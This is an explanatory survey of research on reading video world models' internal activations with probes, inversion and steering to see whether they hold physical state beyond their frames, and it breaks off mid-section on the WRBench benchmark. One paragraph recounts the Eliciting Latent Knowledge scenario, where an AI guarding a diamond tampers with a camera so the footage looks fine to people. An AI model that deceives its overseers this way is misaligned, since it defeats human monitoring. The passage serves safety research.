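# Reading the internal state of video world models beyond what their frames show

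## How video world models work and how their activations are read

A video world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict or generate how a scene continues, sometimes in response to actions such as a robot's movements. Developers use these models to produce training footage for other systems, test driving software, and let robots compare plans before moving. Most output frames, which are all a viewer sees. To produce the frames, the network computes many other numbers, called activations, at its intermediate layers. A young line of research tries to recover facts about the scene from these activations.

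### The scene and its frames

In a video clip, a ball rolls across a table from left to right and passes behind a box. The ball moves at 10 centimetres a second and the box is 20 centimetres wide, so for about two seconds the frames show only the table and the box. The ball still has a position, a speed and a colour, which determine when it comes out on the right and what it looks like. A model that continues the clip correctly has to get these facts from somewhere other than the latest frame.

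Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, give this split a formal shape. They write w_t for the state of the world at time t, which covers the objects, their properties and relations, and the physical variables that matter for what happens next. A frame x_t then comes from a sensing process,

x_t ~ O(· | w_t, π_t)

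where π_t describes the camera. The frame depends only on the part of the state that the camera takes in, and resolution and compression discard more, so different states can yield the same frame. A box with a ball behind it looks just like a box with nothing behind it. The survey has a separate symbol, s_t, for the state that a model builds internally from the frames. In general s_t differs from w_t, since it may lack facts or get them wrong. Reading a model's activations is an attempt to find out what s_t contains.

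Unseen state is anything true of the simulated scene that the output frames omit or show wrongly. There are three kinds, and the ball gives an example of each.

Some quantities can't be read from a single frame. A still of the ball halfway across the table fits any speed, because speed is the change in position from frame to frame. The pull of gravity on a thrown ball also takes several frames to see, because it shows up as a change in the ball's velocity. A viewer could work out both from the whole clip with a ruler and a stopwatch.

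Objects can also be out of view. While the ball is behind the box, the only evidence for it is in earlier frames, and a model that no longer uses those frames in its computation has lost track of the ball. Keeping track of an object while it is out of sight is called object permanence. Infants show it at five months, according to developmental research cited in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

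Finally, the frames can be wrong. In the generated clip, a hand might lift the box while the ball should still be behind it and reveal a bare table. Each frame may follow smoothly from the one before, even though no possible sequence of events could produce them all. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish temporal coherence, which requires only that neighbouring frames agree, from world consistency, which requires that at least one admissible history of the world could have produced the whole clip. An unedited recording is always world-consistent because real events produced it, but a model's output may not be.

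Misleading footage also draws safety researchers to the subject. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by choosing actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. An action that tampers with the camera yields footage that looks fine, but the predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the tampering, or it could not have predicted that footage. How to extract that information from the model is an open problem.

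World models in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, often keep their state as an explicit variable and update it by a rule S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), where S_t is the state and A_t is the agent's action. Large video generators mostly have no such variable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them stateless in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, because the state at time t is simply the sequence of frames so far, which the model processes with attention. Researchers therefore can't read an object such as a ball from a dedicated state variable. If the model represents the ball at all, it does so in the activations it computes from the frames, and where to look depends on how the model works.

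### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Most large video generators are latent diffusion models, which gradually turn random numbers into a video while working in a compressed space. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress video and restore it, maps a clip to a much smaller array called the latent. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studies three open models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. Their autoencoders all shrink height and width eightfold and time about fourfold. They encode the first frame alone and each later group of four frames together, so an 81-frame clip becomes 21 latent frames.

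The version of Wan 2.1 in that study generates frames of 480 by 832 pixels, which correspond to latent frames of 60 by 104. The model divides each latent frame into two-by-two patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. This gives 30 × 52 = 1,560 tokens per latent frame and 32,760 for the whole clip. Each token represents an area of 16 by 16 pixels over roughly four frames, so while the ball is in view, it covers a small group of tokens in each latent frame.

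A diffusion transformer processes these tokens through a stack of blocks, 40 in this model. Each block updates every token's vector using attention, in which a token takes in a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors. Because attention here spans the whole clip, the token that covers the ball in the tenth latent frame can draw on where the ball was in the fifth or will be in the fifteenth. The activations that researchers record are the vectors that come out of each block.

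To train the network, developers take the latent of a real clip, blend it with random noise, and have the network work out which way to move to get back to the clip. Write Z_1 for the clean latent, Z_0 for an array of pure noise of the same size, and t for a clock that runs from 0 to 1. The blend is

Z_t = (1 − t) Z_0 + t Z_1

and the share of noise that remains, 1 − t, is the noise level. Going from noise to clip along this straight line means changing at the constant rate Z_1 − Z_0. The network receives Z_t, t and any conditions, such as a text prompt or the clip's first frame. It returns a velocity v(Z_t, t), and training reduces the squared distance between that velocity and Z_1 − Z_0. This recipe is flow matching; in the older form of diffusion the network predicts the noise itself.

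At generation time there is no clean latent to aim at, and the model follows its own velocities. It draws Z_0 at random and solves

dZ/dt = v(Z, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps. The simplest method is Euler's, which Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, write as

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + Δt · v(Z_k, t_k)

If one entry of the latent starts at −1.0, the step size is 0.25, and the network returns a velocity of 1.6, the entry moves to −1.0 + 0.25 × 1.6 = −0.6. The network then runs again on the whole updated latent, and if it now returns 1.2, the entry moves to −0.3. A very noisy latent is compatible with many clips, and the squared penalty pushes the network towards the average over all of them. As the noise clears, fewer clips fit, so the velocity changes. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into frames.

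Each denoising step runs every block, which in Wan 2.1 produces about 1.3 million activation vectors (40 blocks times 32,760 tokens). Reading the ball's speed from them requires choosing a block, a noise level and a set of tokens.

### Models that predict features, pixels or codes

Other video models do not use denoising. Researchers can inspect their activations too, but each design also produces a prediction that they can read directly.

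V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built at Meta, works by masked prediction in feature space and produces no pixels. It cuts a clip into blocks of two frames by 16 by 16 pixels and drops some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors together with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a vector for each missing one. The target is the vector that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip, and training minimises the absolute difference between the two. (The slow copy is there because otherwise both networks could settle on the same constant output, which would bring the error to zero and teach them nothing.) Since prediction and target live in the same space, the gap between them is a quantity to read. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed how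 in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025): give the model the first frames of a clip, have it predict the rest, and the training loss becomes a measure of how far the actual future departs from the predicted one. Xie and Alanwar read the prediction itself. They remove the stretch of video where the ball should be, let the predictor fill it with vectors ẑ, and run the encoder on two complete videos that differ only in that stretch, one with the ball and one without. Their measure is

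e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

which is positive when the prediction lies nearer the world that has a ball in it.

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) applies the same masking idea to pixels. It hides 90 to 95 per cent of a clip, runs an encoder on the few visible tokens, and has a decoder reconstruct the missing pixels under a squared-error loss. The mask covers the same image positions in every frame, which is called tube masking. If the mask changed from frame to frame, the network could often copy a missing patch from the previous frame, where the patch would be visible and almost unchanged. Xie and Alanwar read the reconstruction by testing whether the decoder's pixel values are closer to the patches of the video with the ball or to those of the video without it.

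Cosmos-Predict1, from NVIDIA, generates video much as a language model generates text. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a tokenizer that compresses video eightfold in time and sixteenfold in height and width and maps it to a sequence of integers, and a transformer that learns to predict each integer from the ones before it. Each token is an entry in a fixed codebook, whereas a diffusion transformer's token is a vector. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these predicted probabilities, so a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to two endings. Xie and Alanwar describe two complications in doing this for hidden objects. First, one chunk of tokens covers 1.07 seconds at their frame rate, and only the first chunk in which the two endings differ is usable, because after that the model's input already shows the ball.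 Second, balls are harder to predict than plain boxes, regardless of what came before. They therefore take the log-likelihood of the ending with the ball minus that of the ending without it, and subtract the same difference for a box that never held a ball.

### Training a probe and checking it

The activations in the middle of a network are vectors of thousands of numbers, and a person can't read a property such as a ball's speed directly from them. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a labelled property from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe's output for a given video is called a readout.

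Kneifl and colleagues rendered 200 clips per scenario in a physics simulator, which supplies the exact speed, direction or gravity for each. For each clip they averaged the activations over a disk of tokens around the ball, one or two per cent of the total, at one block and one noise level. That leaves one vector h_i and one known quantity y_i per clip. Ridge regression then picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise

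Σ_i (y_i − b − w·h_i)² + λ‖w‖²

For centred data the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy, where the rows of H are the vectors h_i. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. This matters here because each vector has far more entries than there are clips, so an unpenalised regression could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including wrong ones.

For the same reason, fit on the training clips is worth nothing as evidence, and the score has to come from clips that the probe never met. The usual score is

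R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

with ŷ_i the probe's readout and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing the mean every time gets 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean goes negative.

This example uses one activation instead of thousands to show the arithmetic. Four training clips have centred activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and ball speeds of 4, 6, 9 and 13 centimetres a second, with a mean of 8. The products of activation and centred speed sum to 21, and the squared activations sum to 10. With λ = 0.5, the weight is 21 / (10 + 0.5) = 2, so the probe's speed estimate is 8 + 2h, where h is the centred activation. For three held-out clips with activations of −1.5, 0.5 and 2, the estimates are 5, 9 and 12. If the true speeds are 4, 9 and 11, the squared errors sum to 2, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 26, and R² is 1 − 2/26, or about 0.92.

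Training and held-out data must come from different videos. Frames from one clip are so similar that a probe trained on some of them could recognise the clip from the rest and output the speed it had memorised. Kneifl and colleagues divide the 200 clips into five groups, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been held out once. They choose λ using only the training groups.

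A further check is to shuffle the labels. If the four toy clips are given the speeds 6, 13, 4 and 9 instead of their own, the products sum to −3, the weight becomes −0.29, and R² on the same held-out clips drops to −0.30. With so few clips, R² can vary widely from one shuffle to the next, so the check needs many repetitions. Kneifl and colleagues refitted every probe on 50 shuffles and got a mean R² of −0.056, about what a procedure without leaks should give. If the shuffled probes had scored well above zero, the scores on the true labels would have meant little.

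Shuffling cannot show where the information came from. The ball's speed may already be easy to read from the compressed video that enters the network, so a high probe score does not show that the transformer computed it. To check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the input (in this case the noisy latent plus the first-frame latent that the model receives as a condition) and compare the scores. Here, a property is decodable when a probe predicts it on held-out videos better than a stated baseline of this sort. The probe is also kept linear because a deeper one could compute speed from a series of positions by itself. Even a linear probe, however, can succeed on a property that the model does not use.

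For a yes-or-no property, the probe is a classifier and is scored by its accuracy. Esmati and colleagues train a separate probe for each block and each denoising step to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Guessing gets 50 per cent on this task.

### Getting activations for a labelled clip

When a video model generates its own clip, called a rollout, researchers can read its activations but usually have no label for a quantity such as a ball's true speed. A simulator can provide that label but has no activations. Researchers therefore feed labelled clips into the video model, which they can do in two ways for a diffusion model.

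Adding noise is a way to get a clip's activations that takes little compute. Researchers encode the clip, blend its latent with random noise at a chosen level, run the network once and record the activations. Kneifl and colleagues do this at six noise levels, from 99 per cent noise down to about 14 per cent. The network was trained on blends like these. Esmati and colleagues object that a deterministic sampler reaches each clip from one particular starting noise along one particular path. Fresh random noise puts the latent off that path, more so at high noise levels, so the recorded activations belong to a state the model would not have passed through on its way to that clip.

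Their alternative is inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from the clean latent to recover the path. An exact backward Euler step has to satisfy

Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v(Z_k, t_k)

and the unknown Z_k sits on both sides, inside the network. Solving that takes an iterative procedure at every step and roughly ten times the computing. Esmati and colleagues settle for an approximation and evaluate the velocity at the point they already have:

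Z_k ≈ Z_{k+1} − Δt · v(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1})

The error from this approximation depends on the step size. Suppose the velocity equals Z, and Z starts at 1. A forward step of 0.1 takes Z to 1.1, and the approximate backward step returns 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99, an error of 0.01. With a step of 0.01, Z goes to 1.01 and back to 0.9999, an error of 0.0001. Making the step ten times smaller makes each error a hundred times smaller but requires ten times as many steps, so the total error shrinks about tenfold. Esmati and colleagues use 100 steps and check whether running the recovered noise forward reproduces the original video. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that probes will work, because with 20 steps the video still came back nearly intact while their probes fell close to chance.

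Adding noise takes one pass and gives the network familiar input, but it leaves the model's own generation path, a limitation that Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge. Inversion stays near that path but needs a pass for every step, and its quality is hard to judge from the reconstruction. Inversion can also be applied to a clip that the model has just generated, which becomes useful once researchers start to alter the generation process.

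### Decoding and intervening

A good probe score shows that activations correlate with a property of the scene, but not that the later blocks, and so the frames, depend on those activations. To test this, researchers change the activations during generation and check whether the video changes.

One kind of intervention is damage. Esmati and colleagues pick a block and replace its output h at every denoising step with

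h + α · σ(h) ⊙ ε

where ε is random noise, σ(h) is the spread of each token's own values and α sets the strength. Scaling by σ(h) makes a given α equally severe in blocks whose activations differ in size. They generate a clip with the damaged block and another from the same starting noise without the damage, invert both, and compare how implausible the plausibility probes rate them. A large gap means that the block matters for whether the result looks physical. The judge in this test is still a probe, so any bias in the probe carries over, and a damaged block can spoil a video in ways that have nothing to do with physics.

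Steering, the more targeted intervention, pushes the activations along a chosen direction, often a probe's weight vector, to test one specific interpretation of them. Kneifl and colleagues try it on the direction in which a ball rolls. They use only random seeds for which the unaltered model rolls the ball to the left, rotate each token's vector part of the way towards the probe's direction for "right" while the latent is still very noisy, and count how many clips flip. As a control, they push towards "left", which should flip none. They also compare steering with a text prompt that asks for a rightward roll, since steering is only interesting if it moves the ball more reliably than the prompt does.

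## The view that models hold more than their frames show

Video generators often produce clips that break physical rules. Some researchers think that the networks still represent physical structure, and that part of it is lost before the frames appear. Esmati and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a paper subtitled *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show*.

Esmati and colleagues point out that diffusion models are not explicitly trained on physics, and that a network could do well in training by reproducing familiar motion patterns. Studies they cite suggest that generators do this, copying the motion of the nearest training example when they go beyond the range of their training data. If physical structure still appears in the activations, they argue, the network must have built it as a by-product of denoising. A faulty clip would not prove that this structure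 is absent, because an error anywhere in the many computations between a middle block and the finished frames can spoil the clip.

### Probing for possible and impossible events

Esmati and colleagues test this on two benchmarks of matched clips. IntPhys shows simulated scenes with objects and screens. In its impossible clips, an object vanishes behind a screen, changes shape while hidden, or reappears where its motion could not have taken it. InfLevel shows real objects and covers continuity, gravity and solidity (the rule that one object cannot pass through another). Each impossible clip has a possible twin that differs only in the violation, so recognising the scenery does not help a probe.

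After inverting each clip, they average each block's output over all tokens, which gives one vector per clip, block and step. They use three models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B (the number in each name is the parameter count in billions). In WAN-1.3B, the smallest, the vector has 1,536 entries. They train the linear probes on 60 per cent of the clips and score them on the rest. The main scores come from rating one clip at a time, which is harder than picking the impossible clip from a pair.

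A probe on WAN-1.3B, halfway from noise to clip, averages 81.27 per cent over the categories of both benchmarks. The same kind of probe on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L averages 71.36 per cent. All three diffusion models score higher than all four encoders, which are two sizes each of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. On the autoencoder latents, the probe scores at chance in every category.

The signal is weak in the first blocks and peaks past the middle of the network, at block 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX. WAN's best block reaches 88.9 per cent. Noise level matters much less than depth. In every model, the best block stays above 76 per cent from almost pure noise to almost clean video and drops below that only at the clean end. Other groups have found related signals by adding noise instead of inverting. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) could partly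 separate plausible from implausible videos by their mid-layer features, even at high noise. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that physical information about a scene arises inside the transformer during denoising.

Esmati and colleagues rely heavily on the chance score on the latents to argue that the network constructs the signal. The score supports a slightly narrower claim, that the transformer turns information already in the latents into a form that a linear probe can read. Whatever a block computes about a clip comes from the input latent, so the information must be there in some form. A linear probe can't read it there because judging whether a ball's reappearance fits its earlier path requires comparing frames, which a weighted sum doesn't do. Some of the transformation might happen without any training, since even a transformer with random weights mixes information across frames, but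 Esmati and colleagues give no score for an untrained network.

Another problem is that InfLevel's gravity and solidity clips depend on earlier footage, as Garrido and colleagues point out in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They say that without footage showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, nobody can tell whether an object that drops through it has broken a rule. If all six categories count equally and WAN's probe were guessing on these two, the other four would have to average 97 per cent to bring the mean to 81.27, yet the best single block reaches 88.9. So the probe must be doing better than chance on gravity and solidity. Either the clips included the earlier footage, which Esmati and colleagues do not mention in describing their data, or the probe found some pattern that correlates with the label but has little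 to do with physics. The IntPhys results don't have this problem and deserve more weight.

The signal also weakens on harder videos. On IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and more complicated occlusions, every diffusion model and encoder that Esmati and colleagues tested scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent.

### Reading position and velocity

A yes-or-no label could be predicted from a crude cue, so Esmati and colleagues also try to predict quantities. They use simulated clips of a ball launched along a parabola with known starting position x₀ and velocity v₀, and fit a linear regression to predict these values from a single block at the halfway point. The best block of every model predicts x₀ with an R² of at least 0.99. For v₀, the R² is at least 0.99 for CogVideoX and LTX, and 0.88 for WAN. The diffusion models were not trained on labels for either quantity.

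These scores are as good as those of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, but the paper reports no scores for the autoencoder latents, so we can't tell whether the transformer added anything. A ball's starting position is visible in the first frame, so a probe might well be able to read it from those latents alone. Velocity is more interesting because no single frame contains it.

Of the three models, WAN is the best at spotting impossible events and the worst at velocity. Esmati and colleagues suggest that its width explains both results. On their account, a network with only 1,536 numbers per token keeps the coarse course of events that denoising needs and drops fine detail. CogVideoX (1,920) and LTX (2,048) also have room for texture, and their plausibility signal is spread more thinly. Best-block accuracy does fall as width grows, but there are only three models and they differ in many other ways,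 so Esmati and colleagues call the trend suggestive.

### Why twenty inversion steps are too few

WAN's probe accuracy is 0.82 with 100 inversion steps but only 0.57 with 20, although the video reconstructed with 20 steps still looks right. Using 40 steps recovers most of the lost accuracy, and further steps add little.

Part of the explanation is numerical. Esmati and colleagues show that each approximate backward step of size h goes wrong by about h²M at most, where M bounds how fast the velocity changes along the path. Every further step can stretch the existing error by a factor of 1 + hL, where L bounds how strongly the velocity reacts to a change in the latent. Over the 1/h steps from clip to noise, the total error is at most about

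M · h · (e^L − 1) / L

h is 0.05 with 20 steps and 0.01 with 100 steps, so the bound is five times as large for the 20-step run.

The reconstruction can still look right because it tests only where the forward run ends. A coarse run stays close enough to the exact path, the one the model would take if it followed its velocities exactly, to reproduce the clip, but its intermediate states are different. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal is in the states along the exact path. To check this, they repeated the 20-step inversion with Heun's method, which averages the velocities at the two ends of each step. This recovered part of the lost accuracy.

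The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results from added noise. Adding noise also moves states off the model's path, yet Tang and colleagues and Kneifl and colleagues still get usable readouts from them. Whether the network was trained on similar inputs may matter more. A coarse inversion may produce latents that resemble neither a proper blend of clip and noise nor a point on the exact path. Nobody has yet separated these two explanations. Either way, a probe's failure on a poorly inverted clip is weak evidence about what the model represents.

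### A test that needs no probe

A trained probe always raises the question of how much the probe itself learned from its labels. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, avoid the question by using a number that every diffusion model already produces, its denoising loss. (ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted *LikePhys* for 2026.) They blend a clip x with known noise ε, ask the network to predict the noise, and measure the squared error, averaged over ten evenly spaced noise levels:

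L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here x_t is the blend at level t and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. A flow-matching network also gives an estimate of the starting noise, Z_t − t · v(Z_t, t). Up to a constant, the loss is an upper bound on the clip's negative log-likelihood, so a lower loss suggests that the model assigns the clip a higher probability. A model that has learned how the world moves should therefore have a lower loss on a possible clip than on its impossible twin.

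Yuan and colleagues rendered twelve scenarios in a simulator, from colliding balls and swinging pendulums to waving cloth, pouring water and moving shadows. Each has ten variations in shape, texture or setting, and each variation has several valid clips and several with one deliberate violation, such as a ball that bounces too high. Their score, the Plausibility Preference Error, is the share of valid–invalid pairs that the loss puts in the wrong order:

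PPE = (1/R) Σ_r (1 / (M_r N_r)) Σ_j Σ_k 1[ L(x⁺_{r,j}) ≥ L(x⁻_{r,k}) ]

R is the number of variations, M_r and N_r are the numbers of valid and invalid clips in variation r, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If two valid clips have losses of 0.20 and 0.24 and two invalid clips have losses of 0.22 and 0.27, only one of the four valid-invalid pairs (0.24 and 0.22) is in the wrong order, so the error is 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

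The twelve models' average error rates ranged from 43.6 per cent (Hunyuan T2V) to 60.8 per cent (AnimateDiff, an older design). The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX1.5-5B both averaged 43.8. These averages are close to chance, but results varied widely between scenarios. The large Wan model had an error of 13.3 per cent on pendulums and 15.0 on falling droplets, against 64.0 on river flow and 61.7 on a block sliding down a slope. Some results were far worse than guessing, with the text-to-video model Mochi ranking 84.4 per cent of pairs wrongly for a cube that crashes into a pyramid of spheres. Yuan and colleagues suspect that impossible clips can be visually simpler, and so easier to denoise.

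They also ran the method on the development set of IntPhys, the benchmark where Esmati and colleagues got high probe scores. The large Wan model had an error of 50.8 per cent, LTX 47.5, and two versions of CogVideoX 46.4 and 43.6. Only Hunyuan T2V, at 30.5, did clearly better than chance. So for Wan, LTX and CogVideoX, a linear probe on the activations can tell possible from impossible clips, but the denoising loss hardly separates them.

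The view predicts roughly this gap, with information present in the middle blocks but missing from the output. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model versions differ (14 billion parameters for Wan here, 1.3 billion in the probing study) and the loss averages over the entire clip, so error elsewhere may hide a small violation in one corner. The gap is also a problem for the view, because if a signal has almost no effect on which clips get a high likelihood, it can't do much to keep generated clips physically plausible.

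*LikePhys* makes one comparison between the models' internal scores and their output. Human raters scored clips that the models generated from prompts for the same scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranking by these ratings and the ranking by PPE agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.44, which means they put about 72 per cent of model pairs in the same order, ties aside. The best of three automatic video judges reached 0.39 against the same human ranking. Models with a better internal score thus tend to generate clips that look more physically plausible, which suggests that what the loss measures also shows in the frames to some extent.

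### Prediction as the source of physical structure

On a rival account, a network acquires physical structure by learning to predict in a feature space that it also learns. Garrido and colleagues measured surprise as the gap between the predicted and actual future of a clip. Using this measure, V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs without any training on labels. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, a simulated set with a wider range of physical rules, and 62 per cent on the laboratory films of InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights, as did two multimodal language models from 2024 that had to name the impossible clip in words.

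Their explanation is that a network that predicts features, unlike one that predicts pixels, can ignore what is unpredictable, such as the exact texture of a surface, and use its capacity for what carries over from one moment to the next. Several variations support the idea that the objective matters more than the details of training. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video stayed above 70 per cent on every property, and one with 115 million parameters scored over 85 per cent. But the kind of video mattered a great deal, since a version trained only on short clips of hands manipulating things performed almost at chance.

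These results are for pairs. Garrido and colleagues also scored clips one at a time, a much harder task, on the larger private test set. For object permanence, the best surprise score from their huge model (ViT-H) misordered 0.28 per cent of matched pairs but 19.2 per cent of arbitrary possible–impossible pairs. For the large model (ViT-L), the figures were 1.4 and 40.0 per cent. The team also chose the context length that gave the best result for each property, so the headline figures are upper estimates of the method's performance without tuning.

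Garrido and colleagues claim that this kind of predictive training is sufficient for intuitive physics, and they say explicitly that pixel-predicting models might acquire it too. Esmati and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with theirs, and the two groups disagree only about which training works better.

### Why the rankings disagree

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches directly in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* and ranked V-JEPA first. They froze three V-JEPA models, two VideoMAE models and the generator LTX-Video, then trained three kinds of probe on activations from four depths (and, for LTX, ten noise levels). The linear probe and the small multi-layer network received averaged tokens. The attentive probe received the whole sequence of tokens and had its own attention layers, so it could compare moments of the clip.

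Punzo and colleagues used IntPhys 2 and MVP, a set of video pairs in which two nearly identical clips have opposite correct answers. An IntPhys 2 scene has four clips and counts as right only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, which happens one time in six with random scores. An MVP pair counts as right only if the answers for both clips are right, which happens one time in four with random guessing. The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs they counted as right, using the best V-JEPA model in each case.

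| Probe | IntPhys 2, LTX-Video | IntPhys 2, V-JEPA | MVP, LTX-Video | MVP, V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Multi-layer | 47.1 | 56.9 | 69.2 | 87.3 |
| Attentive | 47.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 94.0 |

The linear probe shows no clear ranking of the models. V-JEPA leads by only one of the 51 scenes in the IntPhys 2 test set. When clips are scored individually, LTX-Video is slightly ahead, with 61.8 per cent against 59.3 for the best V-JEPA. Esmati and colleagues used the same benchmark with a linear probe and averaged tokens, and they also found diffusion models and encoders about level, so the two studies agree where their methods match.

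V-JEPA's lead appears when the probe gets stronger. An attentive probe can itself track an object across tokens and check whether its path makes sense, so the probe may have learned part of the physics. V-JEPA's features seem to suit such a probe better, perhaps because each token encodes more clearly what is where. That helps anyone building a detector, but the linear results are better evidence of what the model already computes.

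The two setups also favoured different models. Punzo and colleagues gave LTX-Video 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels and V-JEPA 16 frames at 384 by 384, almost three times as many pixels. Esmati and colleagues gave their LTX model 97 frames. Even an autoencoder that compresses time only fourfold would turn 16 frames into about four latent frames, which is few for following an object. Punzo and colleagues also used a distilled LTX model with 13 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for Esmati and colleagues, and they describe noise levels but no inversion. If inversion matters as much as Esmati and colleagues think, its absence would have lowered LTX-Video's score. However, LTX-Video's best linear result on IntPhys 2 came at the lowest noise level, where inverted and noised latents should be very similar.

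The comparison in Esmati and colleagues' study has its own bias, against V-JEPA. They probed the encoder, whereas V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys pairs depended on its predictor. The encoder represents whatever clip it receives, and its training doesn't require it to mark an impossible clip as impossible. Their 71.36 per cent is a fair measure of what a linear probe can read from the encoder, but it leaves out the predictor, which produces the system's expectations.

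The strong form of the rival account, that pixel-level training fails to produce physical structure, is less well supported. Its main support is VideoMAEv2's poor score on surprise. But with an attentive probe, Punzo and colleagues got 92.0 per cent of MVP pairs right from VideoMAE and 91.1 per cent from VideoMAEv2, close to the 94.0 per cent from V-JEPA. VideoMAEv2 did badly on IntPhys 2, at 15.7 per cent, which they put down partly to too little training of the probe. The activations of a pixel-predicting model can evidently support physical judgements even when its prediction error does not reflect them. Denoising also has much in common with prediction, since the network must work out the missing content from a noisy clip.

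Part of the signal may not be physics. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip before giving it to the frozen models. This did not change the IntPhys 2 score of the original V-JEPA with the attentive probe, which suggests that this probe used cues that don't depend on frame order. On MVP, shuffling lowered every model's score, by 96 per cent for LTX-Video with the attentive probe. Esmati and colleagues report no such control for their probes.

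### From benchmark clips to the model's own mistakes

The evidence so far concerns videos that researchers fed into a model. Esmati and colleagues go further and write that the signal is there even when the model's own output violates the same laws. To support this, they would need cases in which the model renders a scene wrongly while its activations hold the right answer for that scene.

Their paper has no such case, including in its six appendices. The evidence that outputs go wrong comes from other studies, which used other scenes. The block-corruption experiment does include generated video, but the clips are scored with the probes, so there is no independent label for whether a clip broke a rule.

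The benchmark results support the claim that diffusion models' activations differ in a regular way between clips that obey certain rules and clips that don't. But a model may be able to recognise a mistake without being able to avoid it, just as many people can see that a drawing of a bicycle is wrong but can't draw one that would work. The results don't establish whether a model generating a faulty clip represents the correct scene anywhere at the time. It might have lost the ball in its activations as well as in its frames.

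A plausibility probe would not settle this even if researchers applied it to faulty output. Suppose WAN generates a clip in which a ball rolls behind a box and never comes out, and the probe labels the clip impossible. A viewer could see the same violation in the frames. The activations would then encode that the clip is implausible, but they might not encode where the ball should be. Testing for that would require reading the ball's position from the activations of the run that produced the clip. If that readout kept moving behind the box at the right speed while the frames showed the ball gone, it would be a clear instance of a model holding more than it shows.

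The regression on position and velocity suits such a test, but Esmati and colleagues applied it only to simulated clips that obey the simulator's rules. In those clips, a correct readout always agrees with the frames.

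## The view that models keep no lasting state behind the frames

A video generator could produce convincing clips while keeping no record of anything out of view. When a ball rolls behind a box, such a model would still have the frames in which the ball was visible, but it would not update the ball's position while the ball was hidden. Under this view, activations can still contain physical quantities. A probe could read a ball's speed, for example, because the speed follows from the frames that show the ball. The same probe would recover little about objects out of view.

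The way developers train these models gives some reason to expect that they keep no lasting state. The loss compares the network's output with real footage, so a hidden event affects the loss only if the clip later shows its result. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found no published training objective that rewards a model for getting an unobserved outcome right. Their main evidence, though, comes from the videos that models generate.

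### Targets that return where they were left

Lu and colleagues built WRBench, a benchmark in which the camera looks away from the scene. In one test, a cat stands on a bedroom floor, the prompt says that it jumps onto the bed, and the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should then be on the bed, but in generated clips it may still be on the floor, have vanished, or have split into two cats. Sometimes it slides along with the camera and never leaves the view, so the clip doesn't test what happens when the cat is out of sight.

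The benchmark has 25 kinds of scene, each with four versions of an event. The versions differ in whether the object moves and whether it changes in place, for example by folding or tipping over. Lu and colleagues collected 9,600 videos from 23 models. Some models accept an exact camera path, some also work from a source video or a stored 3D record of the scene, and some get only a text prompt.

They score the return in two steps. First, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) decides whether the test took place: the target must have been hidden for a real interval, have come back, and be clear enough to judge. Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos passed, and the rest get no score for the return. A second vision-language model then answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the target. Each answer becomes a number,

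p = exp(L_yes) / (exp(L_yes) + exp(L_no))

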